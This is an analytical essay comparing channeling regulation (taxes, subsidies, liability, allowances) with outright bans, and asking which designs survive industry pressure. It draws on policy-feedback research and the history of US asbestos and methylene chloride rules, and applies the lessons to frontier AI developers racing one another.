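# Channeling versus prohibiting regulation: which designs have survived industry pressure, and what that implies for frontier AI

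## What channeling, prohibition and durability mean

Governments control dangerous products and activities in two broad ways. They can ban them, as nearly every country has done with leaded petrol for cars, or leave them legal and change how profitable they are, as they do when they tax tobacco. The choice is hardest when several firms are racing to sell a new technology and the government fears what that technology may do. A ban prevents the danger as long as it stays in force, but every firm in the race has a reason to get rid of it. A tax or subsidy lets some of the danger continue, but firms that profit from the policy may defend it.

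Channeling regulation leaves an activity legal but changes its payoffs so that competing firms gain by acting more safely. (Nuclear lawyers use "channelling of liability" more narrowly, to mean placing all liability for an accident on the plant's operator.) A prohibition, or ban, makes a product, use or activity unlawful, with or without exemptions. A moratorium is a prohibition that lawmakers intend to end on a set date or when some condition is met.

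### Five ways to change what pays

A hypothetical dry cleaner, with invented figures, uses 1,000 litres of a toxic solvent a year. A safer machine would do the same work for an extra $10,000 a year. Without a rule, the owner keeps using the solvent, and an owner who switches out of conscience earns less than competitors who don't.

A tax puts a charge on each unit of the harmful thing. At $12 a litre, the owner would owe $12,000 a year, so the safer machine would save $2,000.

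A conditional subsidy is public money, including tax credits and research grants, that goes only to those who meet stated conditions. If the town pays $12,000 a year to any shop with the safer machine, the owner again comes out $2,000 ahead by switching. But the wider effects differ. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) points out in its guidelines for economic analysis that a subsidy lowers firms' average costs and so encourages more production, including by new firms. Each shop may get cleaner while total pollution falls very little, or even rises. Some of the money also goes to people for doing what they would have done anyway. In 2009 the US government's "Cash for Clunkers" scheme paid drivers to trade in old cars, and researchers estimated that most of the funds went to people who would have bought a car that year regardless.

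Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused. Suppose the solvent has a 2% chance each year of leaking and doing $600,000 of damage to the neighbours' wells. Under strict liability, where the neighbours need not show fault, the owner's expected annual bill is 0.02 × $600,000, or $12,000, so switching is cheaper. Under a negligence rule, an owner who took due care owes nothing. Under either rule, the owner can't pay more than their assets are worth. An owner with only $200,000 to lose faces an expected annual loss of $4,000, so keeping the solvent is cheaper.

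A procurement standard is a requirement a product must meet before a government, or someone spending its money, may buy it. If the city hospital sends its laundry only to solvent-free shops, a contract that brings in $12,000 a year of profit is worth the switch. Shops that don't want the hospital's business can ignore the standard.

The last instrument is the tradable allowance, a permit for a fixed quantity that firms may buy and sell. Suppose the town caps solvent use at half of last year's total and gives our owner allowances for 500 litres, and the market price settles at $12 a litre. The owner can keep using the solvent by buying allowances for another 500 litres for $6,000, or switch and sell the original allowances for $6,000, so the difference is again $12,000. A competitor for whom switching would cost $15,000 buys allowances instead, so the shops that can cut their use most cheaply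 make the cuts. Unlike a tax, the cap also fixes the total. If the town lowers the cap every year, it becomes a phase-down, a falling limit on total production or use.

### A test for the mixed cases

Under a ban, that competitor's $15,000 would make no difference, because it would have to stop using the solvent. A rule channels an activity if a firm may lawfully carry it on by paying or by meeting stated conditions, and prohibits the activity if no payment or precaution would make it lawful.

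Legal scholars have long drawn this distinction. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes liability rules, which let anyone override another person's right by paying a value that the state sets, from inalienability rules, which forbid the sale of a right even between willing parties. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), as summarized in the American Enterprise Institute's magazine *Regulation* (1985), defines a price as what one pays for doing something permitted and a sanction as the penalty for doing something forbidden.

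For sorting rules, I think a fine is clearly different in law from a price, even where a firm rich enough to shrug it off treats it as one. The philosopher Mark Migotti also rejects equating the two in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*. A company that has paid its fine has still broken the law, and the state can come back with a larger penalty or a closure order. Cooter offered some practical signs for doubtful cases. A price varies with the harm and ignores the actor's state of mind, while a sanction usually rises with intent and need not track the harm. A price also rises smoothly, whereas a sanction jumps as soon as someone crosses the line. I would therefore expect firms under a tax to fight mainly over the rate, and firms under a ban to fight over definitions and exemptions.

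Liability is a borderline case. The Congressional Research Service's *Market-Based Environmental Management* lists it alongside pollution taxes and trading, while the EPA puts it in a separate section on hybrid and other approaches. Cooter classed strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction. In practice, a firm can continue the activity under either rule if it pays the damages or takes the required care, so both meet the test for channeling.

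Four other mixed forms come up often:

- A ban with exemptions is a prohibition for everything outside the exemptions. If any firm can earn an exemption by meeting a published condition, that part of the rule works like a licence.
- A phase-down channels for as long as firms can still buy allowances. If the schedule runs to zero, it ends as a prohibition.
- A licence makes the activity unlawful without permission, but a firm that meets the terms may proceed, so it falls on the channeling side. It is a weak member of the family, because a licence holder usually gains nothing by being safer than the terms require. If nobody can meet the terms, the licence is a ban in all but name.
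- A ban on public funding alone leaves private money free to carry on. Despite the word "ban", it is a condition on a subsidy.

These distinctions matter because official classifications divide regulation differently. The EPA groups bans with permits and technology standards as "prescriptive" regulation, with a ban as the most stringent kind, and contrasts the whole group with market-based approaches. This puts a filter requirement and an outright ban in the same category, although they have very different implications for whether a firm still has a business.

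### Three senses of durability

Durability is how far a rule persists, but people may mean different things by it. *The Quest for Durability* (Jordan and Moore, 2020), a study of climate policy in the European Union, distinguishes a policy's instruments, goals and outcomes. Slightly adapted, that distinction gives three questions: whether the rule is still law, whether it is as strict as it was, and whether it still changes what firms do. No accepted number of years makes a policy durable, though researchers often look for survival through at least one electoral cycle.

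The answers can differ. Suppose the town bans the solvent and then lays off its only inspector. The ban stays in force and is just as strict, but the shops go on using solvent. Or suppose the town keeps its $12 tax and never adjusts it. At 3% inflation, the extra cost of the safer machine passes $12,000 in the seventh year, and the owner goes back to solvent even though the law hasn't changed. Political scientists call this kind of decay "drift", in which a policy isn't updated as conditions change.

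In 1990 Congress created tradable allowances for sulfur dioxide, the power-plant pollutant behind acid rain, but gave the EPA no authority to tighten the cap when new evidence arrived. The agency therefore cut emissions further through conventional rules. Those rules restricted trading and, according to the EPA, drove the allowance price to zero by 2012. An allowance that costs nothing gives a power company no reason to cut emissions, so the trading programme no longer influenced behavior, though other rules kept emissions under control. Whether the programme counts as durable therefore depends on whether durability means continuing to influence behavior or keeping emissions under control by any means.

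A durable policy is also not necessarily a good one, because a rule that nobody can revise may stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. Jordan and Moore note that some of the most durable policies in transport and agriculture have locked in polluting production methods.

### How firms push back

Industry pressure means regulated firms' efforts to repeal, weaken, delay or escape a rule through legislatures, agencies, courts or non-compliance. The main routes undermine different kinds of durability.

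| Route | How it works | What it mainly weakens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeal | The legislature or agency withdraws the rule | Legal survival |
| Court challenge | Firms sue, and a judge may order vacatur, which cancels an agency's rule | Legal survival |
| Preemption | A national law displaces state or local ones | Legal survival |
| Delay | Officials move the starting date or the deadlines | Strictness |
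| Exemptions | Lawmakers carve out products, uses or small firms | Strictness |
| Starved enforcement | Budget cuts leave too few people to inspect and prosecute | Effect |
| Relocation | Firms move the activity beyond the rule's reach, or threaten to | Effect |

The routes feed one another. A threat to relocate is often most useful as an argument for an exemption, and a delay buys time for a lawsuit or an election. Repeal is the most visible of them, so a count of repealed laws will miss a good deal. (Such counts have another weakness, which is that governments may save their bans for the fights that are hardest to win.)

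Firms can also defeat a rule's purpose while obeying it. From 2011, US fuel economy standards set easier targets for cars with a larger footprint, so that manufacturers would not just shrink their vehicles to comply. Researchers cited by the EPA found that this gave carmakers an incentive to build bigger cars, which reduced the expected fuel savings.

### Frontier AI and the race between its developers

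Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to regulators on several stated assumptions, including that these developers' incentives do not align with the public interest. The usual reason for thinking so is that the developers are racing one another.

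In another example with invented numbers, two companies can each spend four months testing a model or skip the tests. If both test or both skip, they launch together and each earns $50 million. If only one skips, it launches first and earns $80 million, while the other earns $20 million. Each company that skips adds a 10% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $400 million. A company earns more by skipping whether its rival tests ($80 million instead of $50 million) or skips ($50 million instead of $20 million). Both therefore skip, and each earns the same $50 million as if both had tested, but outsiders bear an expected loss of $80 million. If each company is fully liable, skipping costs it an expected $40 million. It would then earn $40 million by skipping instead of $50 million by testing if its rival tests, and $10 million instead of $20 million if its rival skips. Both companies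 would therefore test, as they would under an enforceable ban on untested launches. But a company that could not pay $400 million would be in the same position as the dry cleaner with few assets.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, describe the same mechanism, in which firms race because they get the reward for being first but do not bear all the harm if the invention proves dangerous. In more elaborate models by Fudenberg and Koh, as summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms that share a risk of disaster may race forever if that risk is low, but will not if it is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities from each other.

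Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired up participants and let them choose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that also paid more. Unsafe moves raised a player's own chance of a setback on winning or tying, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher ceiling would make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. Attitudes to risk did not predict choices either. In an analysis not planned in advance, players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the round before. Players who were behind also tended to take more risk, but that result was statistically fragile. I would treat these findings as suggestive. If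 anything, the game may understate the problem, since its risks fell on the player who took them.

The industry's own conduct is more telling. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, recounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once committed in a voluntary policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version of the policy, issued in February 2026 (Anthropic 2026), dropped that pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy kept its name but lost its strictest term without any lobbying or lawsuit. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes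 every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Competition can also improve safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When job candidates say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he writes, the companies they turned down become interested in it. This is an insider's account from a company with an obvious stake, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race. The general point still holds, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the rewards for reliable products can change the outcome. Amodei does not rely on reputation alone, since he wrote in the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier*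 (2026) that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

A race also adds to the political pressure against any rule. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, linked race dynamics directly to more lobbying for deregulation. The race is also international, so no single government can bind all the competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. That argument works against a tax or a liability rule as well as a ban, whenever the rule slows domestic firms but not their foreign rivals.

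## Why some rules outlast the pressure against them

Firms usually attack a rule harder than the public defends it. Suppose a pollution rule costs three companies $100 million a year each and is worth $10 a year to each of 50 million people. The public gains $500 million and the companies lose $300 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company will pay lobbyists to get rid of it, and hardly anyone will give up an evening to defend $10. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It tends to get worse once the law has passed, because most people stop following the issue while the companies keep paying their lobbyists.

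Many rules that cost an industry serious money last for decades, though on that reasoning they should all eventually fall. Political scientists explain this through policy feedback, in which a policy, once in force, creates supporters or opponents who then decide whether it lasts. A rule's supporters, called its constituency, are the firms, workers, officials or citizens who would lose from its repeal.

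### A tax reform that eroded and an airline reform that held

The political scientist Eric Patashnik asked in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) why some major US reforms last while others are weakened or reversed after being signed into law.

Congress gradually undid the Tax Reform Act of 1986 without repealing it. The Act removed or cut back dozens of tax breaks for corporations and wealthy investors, which allowed the government to lower rates for millions of other people. Leaders of both parties got it passed despite hundreds of lobbyists who tried to stop it in committee. Over the next twenty years, politicians of both parties added new breaks, including some for capital gains and the energy industry, and corporate tax shelters multiplied. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) attributes much of this to what the reformers left unchanged. Congress still passed tax bills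 under the old rules, and campaign finance worked as before, so the groups that lost in 1986 could lobby for tax breaks again.

The 1978 deregulation of US airlines has lasted. Until then, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. As late as 1975, according to Altshuler's *The politics of deregulation*, ending this system seemed an academic idea without a political constituency. The 1978 law also set a date for abolishing the board. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms*, citing Patashnik, reports that the carriers that had gained most from the old system then went bankrupt, new airlines appeared, and companies invested in route networks suited to open competition. An airline that has bought planes and leased gates for such a network has a new reason to oppose re-regulation.

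Patashnik concludes that lasting reforms break up the old alliance of interests around a policy and get people to make investments that would lose their value if the reform were repealed. The US government's purchasing reform in the 1990s did only part of this. It loosened the purchasing rules, abolished a forum in which losing bidders for computer contracts could protest, and attracted new suppliers who liked the change. But the old interest groups remained active, and members of Congress could still win attention by looking for scandals. Patashnik therefore doubted that the spirit of the reform would last, and Kelman, who had helped lead it, agreed.

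Airline deregulation is a slightly awkward model for safety rules. It removed restrictions, so competition helped sustain it as soon as the board was gone. A safety rule usually adds costs, so competition works against it unless the rule channels firms towards safer products. A ban can also break up the old alliance, though more crudely, because a company that made only the banned product closes and stops paying lobbyists.

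### How opposition can turn into support

An invented example shows how the balance of political pressure can shift. A new rule costs two firms $20 million a year each. In this example, companies put effort into politics in proportion to the money they have at stake, and the public does nothing. The first firm then retools to make a safer product, and because the rule steers customers towards that product, the firm now gains $15 million a year from the rule. Later a new company enters the market and earns $10 million a year that it could not earn without the rule.

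| Stage | Stake in keeping the rule | Stake in ending it | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule takes effect | 0 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 40 against |
| One firm retools | 15 | 20 | 5 against |
| An entrant arrives | 15 + 10 = 25 | 20 | 5 in favor |

The firm that retools moves the balance by 35, since it takes 20 from one side and adds 15 to the other. The entrant, worth 10, could not have done this alone. The final majority is thin, because if the entrant is short of cash and can put only half its stake into politics, the two sides tie at 20 each.

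If retooling takes three years, the rule also has to survive those years with 40 against it and nothing in its favor. This is consistent with Patashnik's comment to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that programs are most vulnerable in their first decade.

The arithmetic depends on whether a substitute exists, not on whether the rule is a tax or a ban. A substitute is a product or process that does the regulated one's job at an acceptable cost. If the first firm can make one, it may come to support a ban, just as some refrigerant makers came to defend a phase-down of their older gases. If nobody can make one, the balance stays at 40 against a tax, and at 40 against a ban until the two firms either defeat it or close.

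### When supporters fail to appear

By 2013 researchers knew much more about programs that had built a constituency than about those that had not. Patashnik and Zelizer quote the political scientist Andrea Campbell's complaint that the field had mostly studied cases in which policy feedback appeared, and they describe the ways it can fail.

Some laws spread their benefits too thinly. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed US cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding funds, and nobody cared enough about their small share to save the program. Other laws deliver their benefits too late. Under the original Social Security Act, workers began paying taxes in 1937 but would not receive pensions until 1942. The delay worried supporters enough that Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and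 made them more generous.

Opponents can also change what people believe about a law. In 1988 Congress voted by a wide margin to expand Medicare, the health program for older Americans. The law charged the richest beneficiaries up to $800 extra a year. Opponents falsely claimed that every older person would pay the full $800, and support collapsed even among the poorer people who stood to gain most. Congress repealed the law about a year later.

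This problem is harder for safety rules. A subsidy at least pays someone, but the main benefit of a safety rule is an accident that does not happen, and people rarely credit the law for that. In the interview, Patashnik made a similar point about public health regulations, which may save many lives but do not easily build a broad coalition.

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, want analysts to look for such trouble before a law passes. Analysts normally ask whether an option is cost-effective, fair and able to win a vote. Patashnik and Weaver add a checklist of risk factors and warning signs for the years after passage, focused on whether a policy will create supporters or gradually undermine itself. One warning sign, which Patashnik described in the interview, is a policy that quickly imposes large losses on a particular group while spreading its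 benefits across many people. Many bans on profitable products and many taxes fit that description.

After passing the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance reform of 2010, Congress repealed its tax on expensive employer health plans and eliminated the penalty for people who went without insurance. It kept the rule that forbids insurers to charge people more because they are already ill. This prohibition outlasted the tax because millions of people valued it, while few people other than economists liked the tax. The law as a whole was slow to gain support. *Unraveling from Within* (Oberlander and Weaver 2015), which used the law as its test case, found that it was still politically insecure after five years, partly because of feedback that weakened public support.

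In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik (2023) later turned to the opponents, arguing that policies provoke a backlash when they impose losses, overreach or challenge established arrangements. SoRelle (2025), reviewing the book, explains that a sustained backlash needs a motive, the means to organize, and an opportunity such as a friendly court, state or agency. Patashnik used articles in *The New York Times* to catalogue episodes from 1960 to 2019 and found more of them since the 1970s, partly because the parties had moved further apart. SoRelle objects that this definition of backlash is too broad, because companies that lobby to avoid losing money are doing what Olson would have expected. SoRelle would reserve the word for groups who fear a loss of status.

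Whether an industrial regulation lasts depends less on its label than on whether its opponents have the motive and means to fight it. A rich industry has the means, and a ban on a profitable product gives it a strong motive, while taxpayers have little motive to fight a subsidy and almost no means to do so. The theory of feedback may also have been too optimistic from the start. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, Patashnik points out that scholars developed it when party competition was far less intense and new programs could become established more easily after enactment.

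The power to block change both protects rules and threatens them. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) collects 3,590 successful and failed regulatory reforms in 189 countries. In its model, a reform's chances depend on its benefits to society, the number of bodies that can veto it, and the cost of compensating the losers. Repealing a safety rule is also a reform, so it should be harder where many bodies must agree and where firms that invested under the rule would demand compensation. But the same vetoes make the rule hard to update, which leaves it open to drift.

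### Firms that prefer to be regulated

Firms sometimes ask for regulation. Economists have long recommended taxes on pollution, yet governments have more often used direct controls. Yohe's *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* summarizes an explanation that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered in 1975: regulated firms prefer limits on quantity to taxes, and they have the political means to get those limits.

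Another invented example shows the reason. An industry sells 1,000 units a year at $10 each, which just covers its costs. The government wants sales to fall to 800, and at that volume buyers will pay $12. If it taxes each unit $2, the price rises to $12, the firms pay the extra $2 to the government, and some of them close. If it instead divides a quota of 800 units among the existing firms and bars newcomers, the price still rises to $12, but the firms keep the extra $2 on each unit, or $1,600 a year in all. They will defend the quota because it has made them a legal cartel.

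Other economists disputed parts of the argument. Main and Baird (1976), in a comment on the same article, argued that its two-person model of quotas and taxes contained an error, though this is separate from the point about industry profits. Yohe noted that work on uncertainty had already weakened the economists' general case for taxes, so governments may have had better reasons for direct controls than pleasing industry. Still, the broad pattern fits the argument. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, observe that governments had made little use of market-based instruments, and that pollution standards were typically much stricter for new sources than for existing ones. Stricter standards for new sources are wasteful but benefit existing firms.

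The quota in the example lets firms stay in business under a ceiling. An outright ban would eliminate the industry and the $1,600 with it, so the example doesn't show that firms like bans. Voters may favor strict rules more than firms do. In the model in *Regulation versus Taxation* (Alesina and Passarelli, 2013), a majority may choose a rule where a social planner would choose a tax. The majority also sets limits that are too strict when only a small part of the population does the harmful thing and the cost of cutting back rises steeply. That makes strict rules easier to pass against a few actors, who then have strong reason to organize against them.

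A ban can still make money for somebody. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic example in 1983, using laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason for the ban. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial interest in keeping the ban because it removed their legal competition for a day each week. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute (1996) applied the same suspicion to environmental law, arguing that a special-interest policy is easier to enact when it is presented as environmental protection.

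Yandle's alliance between groups with a financial interest in a policy and groups with a moral argument for it can explain durable bans and durable subsidies equally well, but it needs both groups. Farmers, fuel producers and environmental groups all backed European support for biofuels at first. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, some environmentalists changed their minds, which weakened the moral argument for a policy that still benefited farmers and producers financially. The European Union reduced its support but did not end it.

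### Building allies before imposing costs

Jonas Meckling and colleagues turned this reasoning into policy advice in the journal *Science* in 2015. In passages quoted by Grist's *Want a global carbon price*, they describe carbon regulation as imposing costs on "the powerful few" for the sake of "the weak many", which is the problem Olson described. Their solution, with the slogan "Carrots buy sticks", is to start with policies that create winners. For example, a government can require utilities to buy some renewable power, or guarantee a price to people who feed solar power into the grid. Solar and wind companies that grow under these policies then have money, workers and a reason to support tougher rules on their competitors.

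Their evidence is that nearly two-thirds of the 54 countries, states and other bodies that adopted carbon pricing before 2013 had first introduced one of these renewable energy policies. California did so before it set up its carbon market. The US Congress tried to create a national carbon market without substantial federal renewable policies in place, and failed.

The count is weaker evidence for the argument than it may seem, because it covers only places that adopted carbon pricing and leaves out any that subsidized renewable energy but never went on to price carbon. Governments that care about the climate would probably do both anyway, starting with subsidies because they are more popular. Meckling also accepts that the approach may look less efficient on paper. In CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis*, he says the findings run counter to the prevalent view that it is best to start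 by pricing carbon. The new industries don't always win, either. In 2025 Congress cut US clean energy tax credits even though companies had invested because of them.

### Callander's race between policymakers and the AI industry

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, looks at an industry that is still growing. The argument has four steps:

- Policymakers learn about many of a new technology's harms only when people use it widely.
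- The more the industry grows, the faster they learn.
- As it grows, the industry also gains the power to block rules it dislikes.
- By the time policymakers know which rules they want, they may no longer be able to pass them.

For a familiar technology the answer would be to regulate early, but with AI nobody yet knows what the best rules are.

Callander lists four things that affect whether an industry's market success gives it political power: how many voters depend on the industry, whether the public likes it, how much money it can spend, and whether its supporters live where they can decide elections. Money alone can give an industry substantial influence. The cryptocurrency industry was the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle because of its biggest firms' market valuations.

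The early companies may also use their influence against rivals by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers then have a reason to copy those methods instead of trying others. Such a rule could last a long time and still be bad for safety if a company that arrived late had a safer approach.

Callander suggests two remedies. One is to keep economic power away from political decisions, for instance by giving authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry becomes too strong. Callander asks how finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the misconduct of the 2000s. The bureau also shows the limits of this approach, since the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff in 2025. The other is to shape the industry so that the companies with the most money are not the ones with the most jobs and public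 sympathy. These companies would then lobby against one another and might reveal what they know about the technology's risks.

The argument has no equations or data, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly the window closes. It also concerns a policymaker facing one industry. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, adds that governments compete with one another over AI, and that companies can exploit this competition and try to capture the rules. An independent domestic agency would not remove the pressure from competition between governments.

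### What the theories predict for bans and channeling

| Account | A ban should last if | Channeling should last if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patashnik | The firms that opposed it close or switch for good | Firms make investments that repeal would strand |
| Buchanan and Tullock | It removes competitors and leaves existing firms something to sell | Existing firms keep the gains, as under a quota but not under a tax |
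| Yandle | Campaigners and profiting firms both keep supporting it | Campaigners and profiting firms both keep supporting it |
| Meckling and colleagues | Makers of substitutes are already strong | Benefits come before costs |
| Callander | Lawmakers pass it while the industry is weak | The industry cannot turn its growth into political power |

None of these accounts supports the claim that channeling always outlasts prohibition. Subsidies and quotas create supporters with a financial stake more reliably than bans do. But a plain tax takes money from the whole industry and may leave nobody in it better off, so a ban on a product with a good substitute should outlast a tax on a product without one.

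In Patashnik's account, a reform is safer once it has scattered the strongest existing firms, whereas Buchanan and Tullock would expect a rule to last when it protects them. Both kinds of rule may survive, but the protected firms will be defending their profits, so they will resist any tightening that threatens those profits, even if safety requires it.

Callander and Meckling disagree about timing. Callander worries that policymakers will wait until an industry is too powerful to regulate, while Meckling wants governments to help an industry become powerful so that regulation can follow. In energy, governments can support one industry and regulate another, and solar companies gain when coal companies face stricter rules. In AI, the same few developers might collect a safety subsidy now and fight a stricter rule later. Meckling's strategy would be easier to apply to AI if the subsidies went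 to firms that profit from stricter rules, such as companies that test or secure other companies' models.

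## Bans on chemicals and their fate in the courts

Policy feedback takes time, because few firms will invest around a rule that may not last. US bans on chemicals often don't get that time, because manufacturers can sue as soon as the EPA issues a ban, and a court can cancel it before a constituency has formed to defend it. Courts did this to the agency's 1989 ban on asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre that causes cancer, and again in September 2026 to a ban on most uses of a solvent.

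### How the EPA bans a chemical

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976, the EPA must review a new chemical before anyone sells it. But tens of thousands of chemicals already on sale in 1976, including asbestos, could stay on the market without any safety testing, as Rothschild explains in *Unreasonable Risk* (2023). To restrict one of them, the agency has to get through three stages.

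It first has to find that the chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, a phrase the act does not define.

The agency then makes a rule by publishing a proposal, taking comments, and choosing a measure, which can be anything from a warning label to a complete ban. The evidence it gathers forms the rulemaking record. The original act was unusually favorable to companies at this stage, as Nakayama describes in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1992). The agency had to hold hearings and let companies cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. It also had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

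Finally, opponents can challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which must set it aside unless "substantial evidence" in the record as a whole supports it. In most administrative cases, an agency can meet this fairly low standard with less than the weight of the evidence. But Congress told the courts not to apply the ordinary test to these rules, and several appeals courts have concluded that they should review them more closely. The Second Circuit agreed in *Labor Council v. EPA* (2021) but left open how much more closely.

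### The 1989 asbestos ban

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the danger was so well known. Rothschild cites a low estimate of 300,000 US deaths from it over the twentieth century. The agency announced in October 1979 that it was considering a rule, and issued the final version in July 1989. Some of the delay came from a dispute with the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews agencies' rules for the president. They disagreed about whether the workplace safety agency should handle asbestos instead, and about how to weigh costs against benefits. The rulemaking record eventually reached 45,000 pages.

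The rule banned all but the most essential uses, in three stages:

- August 1990: flooring, clothing, roofing felt, pipeline wrap and any new use of asbestos
- August 1993: brake linings and similar friction products, and some other car parts
- August 1996: most remaining building materials, such as cement shingles and roof coatings

Manufacturers called the ban "the death penalty" in their briefs. They argued that it would prevent few cancer deaths for its cost, that the substitutes might also be dangerous, and that workplace controls could reduce the risk without a ban. They also complained that the EPA had relied on exposure figures borrowed from similar activities and had not put them in the record before public comment closed.

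The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, unanimously vacated most of the rule in October 1991. Its opinion, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Smith, 1991), is still the starting point for arguments about US chemical bans. The court found procedural defects, but two objections to the EPA's analysis mattered more.

The EPA had compared its ban only with leaving asbestos as it was. The court held that the agency could impose a total ban only after showing that the less burdensome measures in the old act would not provide adequate protection. An example with invented figures shows why the court objected. Suppose a product will cause 100 deaths. Dust controls would prevent 90 of them for $50 million, and a ban would prevent all 100 for $250 million. The ban costs $2.5 million per life saved compared with doing nothing, but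 $20 million per life compared with dust controls, because it saves ten more lives for another $200 million. If preventing 90 deaths counts as adequate protection, the act required the dust controls, even if saving the other ten lives would be worth the extra $200 million.

The court's other objection was to the EPA's use of unquantified benefits. It accepted that such benefits could decide a close case, but said the agency could not use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost, however high.

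A small part of the rule survived. After the EPA asked for clarification, the court limited that part to products that nobody was making, importing or processing when the agency issued the rule, so the remaining ban covered only asbestos products that no company was earning money from (ELR, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, 1991).

### The retreat after 1991

The EPA did not reissue the rule, and it did not try to ban any other existing chemical under the same section during the 25 years the old act remained in force. Officials and environmental groups reasoned that if ten years of work on asbestos had not satisfied the courts, nothing would. The ruling thus let companies keep selling asbestos and also deterred the agency from trying to ban other substances.

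Nakayama thought the court was right, reasoning that a toxic substance is neither wholly safe nor wholly unsafe and that an agency should count what society loses by giving it up. Rothschild, working from EPA archives, accepts that the agency's analysis was poor but rejects the lesson most people drew. The EPA already had the information to quantify many more of the ban's benefits, and Rothschild argues that if it had done so, it could have justified the ban even on a cost-benefit test.

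If Rothschild is right, the legal burden was heavy but possible to meet, and the agency's own choices did much of the damage. The argument is persuasive about total costs and benefits but less conclusive about the comparison in the example above, because a ban can be worth its total cost and still be rejected in favor of a cheaper measure that is good enough.

### What Congress changed in 2016

Pressure for a new law came partly from the chemical industry. By the 2010s the states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, and manufacturers wanted uniform national rules because they could not easily make a different product for each state. Maine's restriction on the plastics ingredient BPA, for instance, led the toymaker Hasbro to remove it from all its products. Democrats in Congress wanted above all to stop the EPA from weighing costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable,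 and they got that by agreeing to wider preemption of state rules.

The Second Circuit's opinion sets out the main changes to the procedure:

| Question | 1976 act | Since 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the EPA evaluate existing chemicals? | No, it could choose | Yes, a minimum number, with deadlines |
| Do costs affect whether a risk is unreasonable? | Yes | No |
| How far must a rule go? | Far enough to protect "adequately" | Until the chemical no longer presents the unreasonable risk |
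| Must the EPA pick the least burdensome measure? | Yes | No, but it must consider costs, an alternative measure and, before a ban, whether substitutes will be available |
| What must it show in court? | Substantial evidence in the whole record | The same |

Rothschild thinks that Democrats made a bad bargain when they gave up state powers in exchange for removing cost-benefit analysis. In this account, the asbestos rule was defeated by weak evidence and disputes between agencies, not by cost-benefit analysis, and the bargain left both problems in place. The last row of the table supports this criticism, since Congress changed what the EPA had to prove but not how closely judges would check the proof.

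The new law did allow the EPA to impose a modest ban. Methylene chloride is a solvent that strips paint and can kill people who breathe its fumes in a closed room. The EPA began investigating it in 1985, and by 2014 had counted 49 deaths since 1976. In 2019 it banned the solvent in paint removers for consumers and barred retailers from selling such removers to anyone. An industry group sued, arguing among other things that the EPA had underestimated the cost to companies that mix these products.

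The Second Circuit upheld the rule on its merits in 2021. The EPA had found workable substitutes for almost every consumer use, and many retailers had already announced that they would drop the product. The agency estimated that developing replacement products would cost about $27,000 a year. Mixers could also keep selling the solvent for commercial use, which the rule did not restrict. So a prohibition can pass the stricter test in court, at least when it is narrow and inexpensive and the banned product has good substitutes.

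### The September 2026 ruling on methylene chloride

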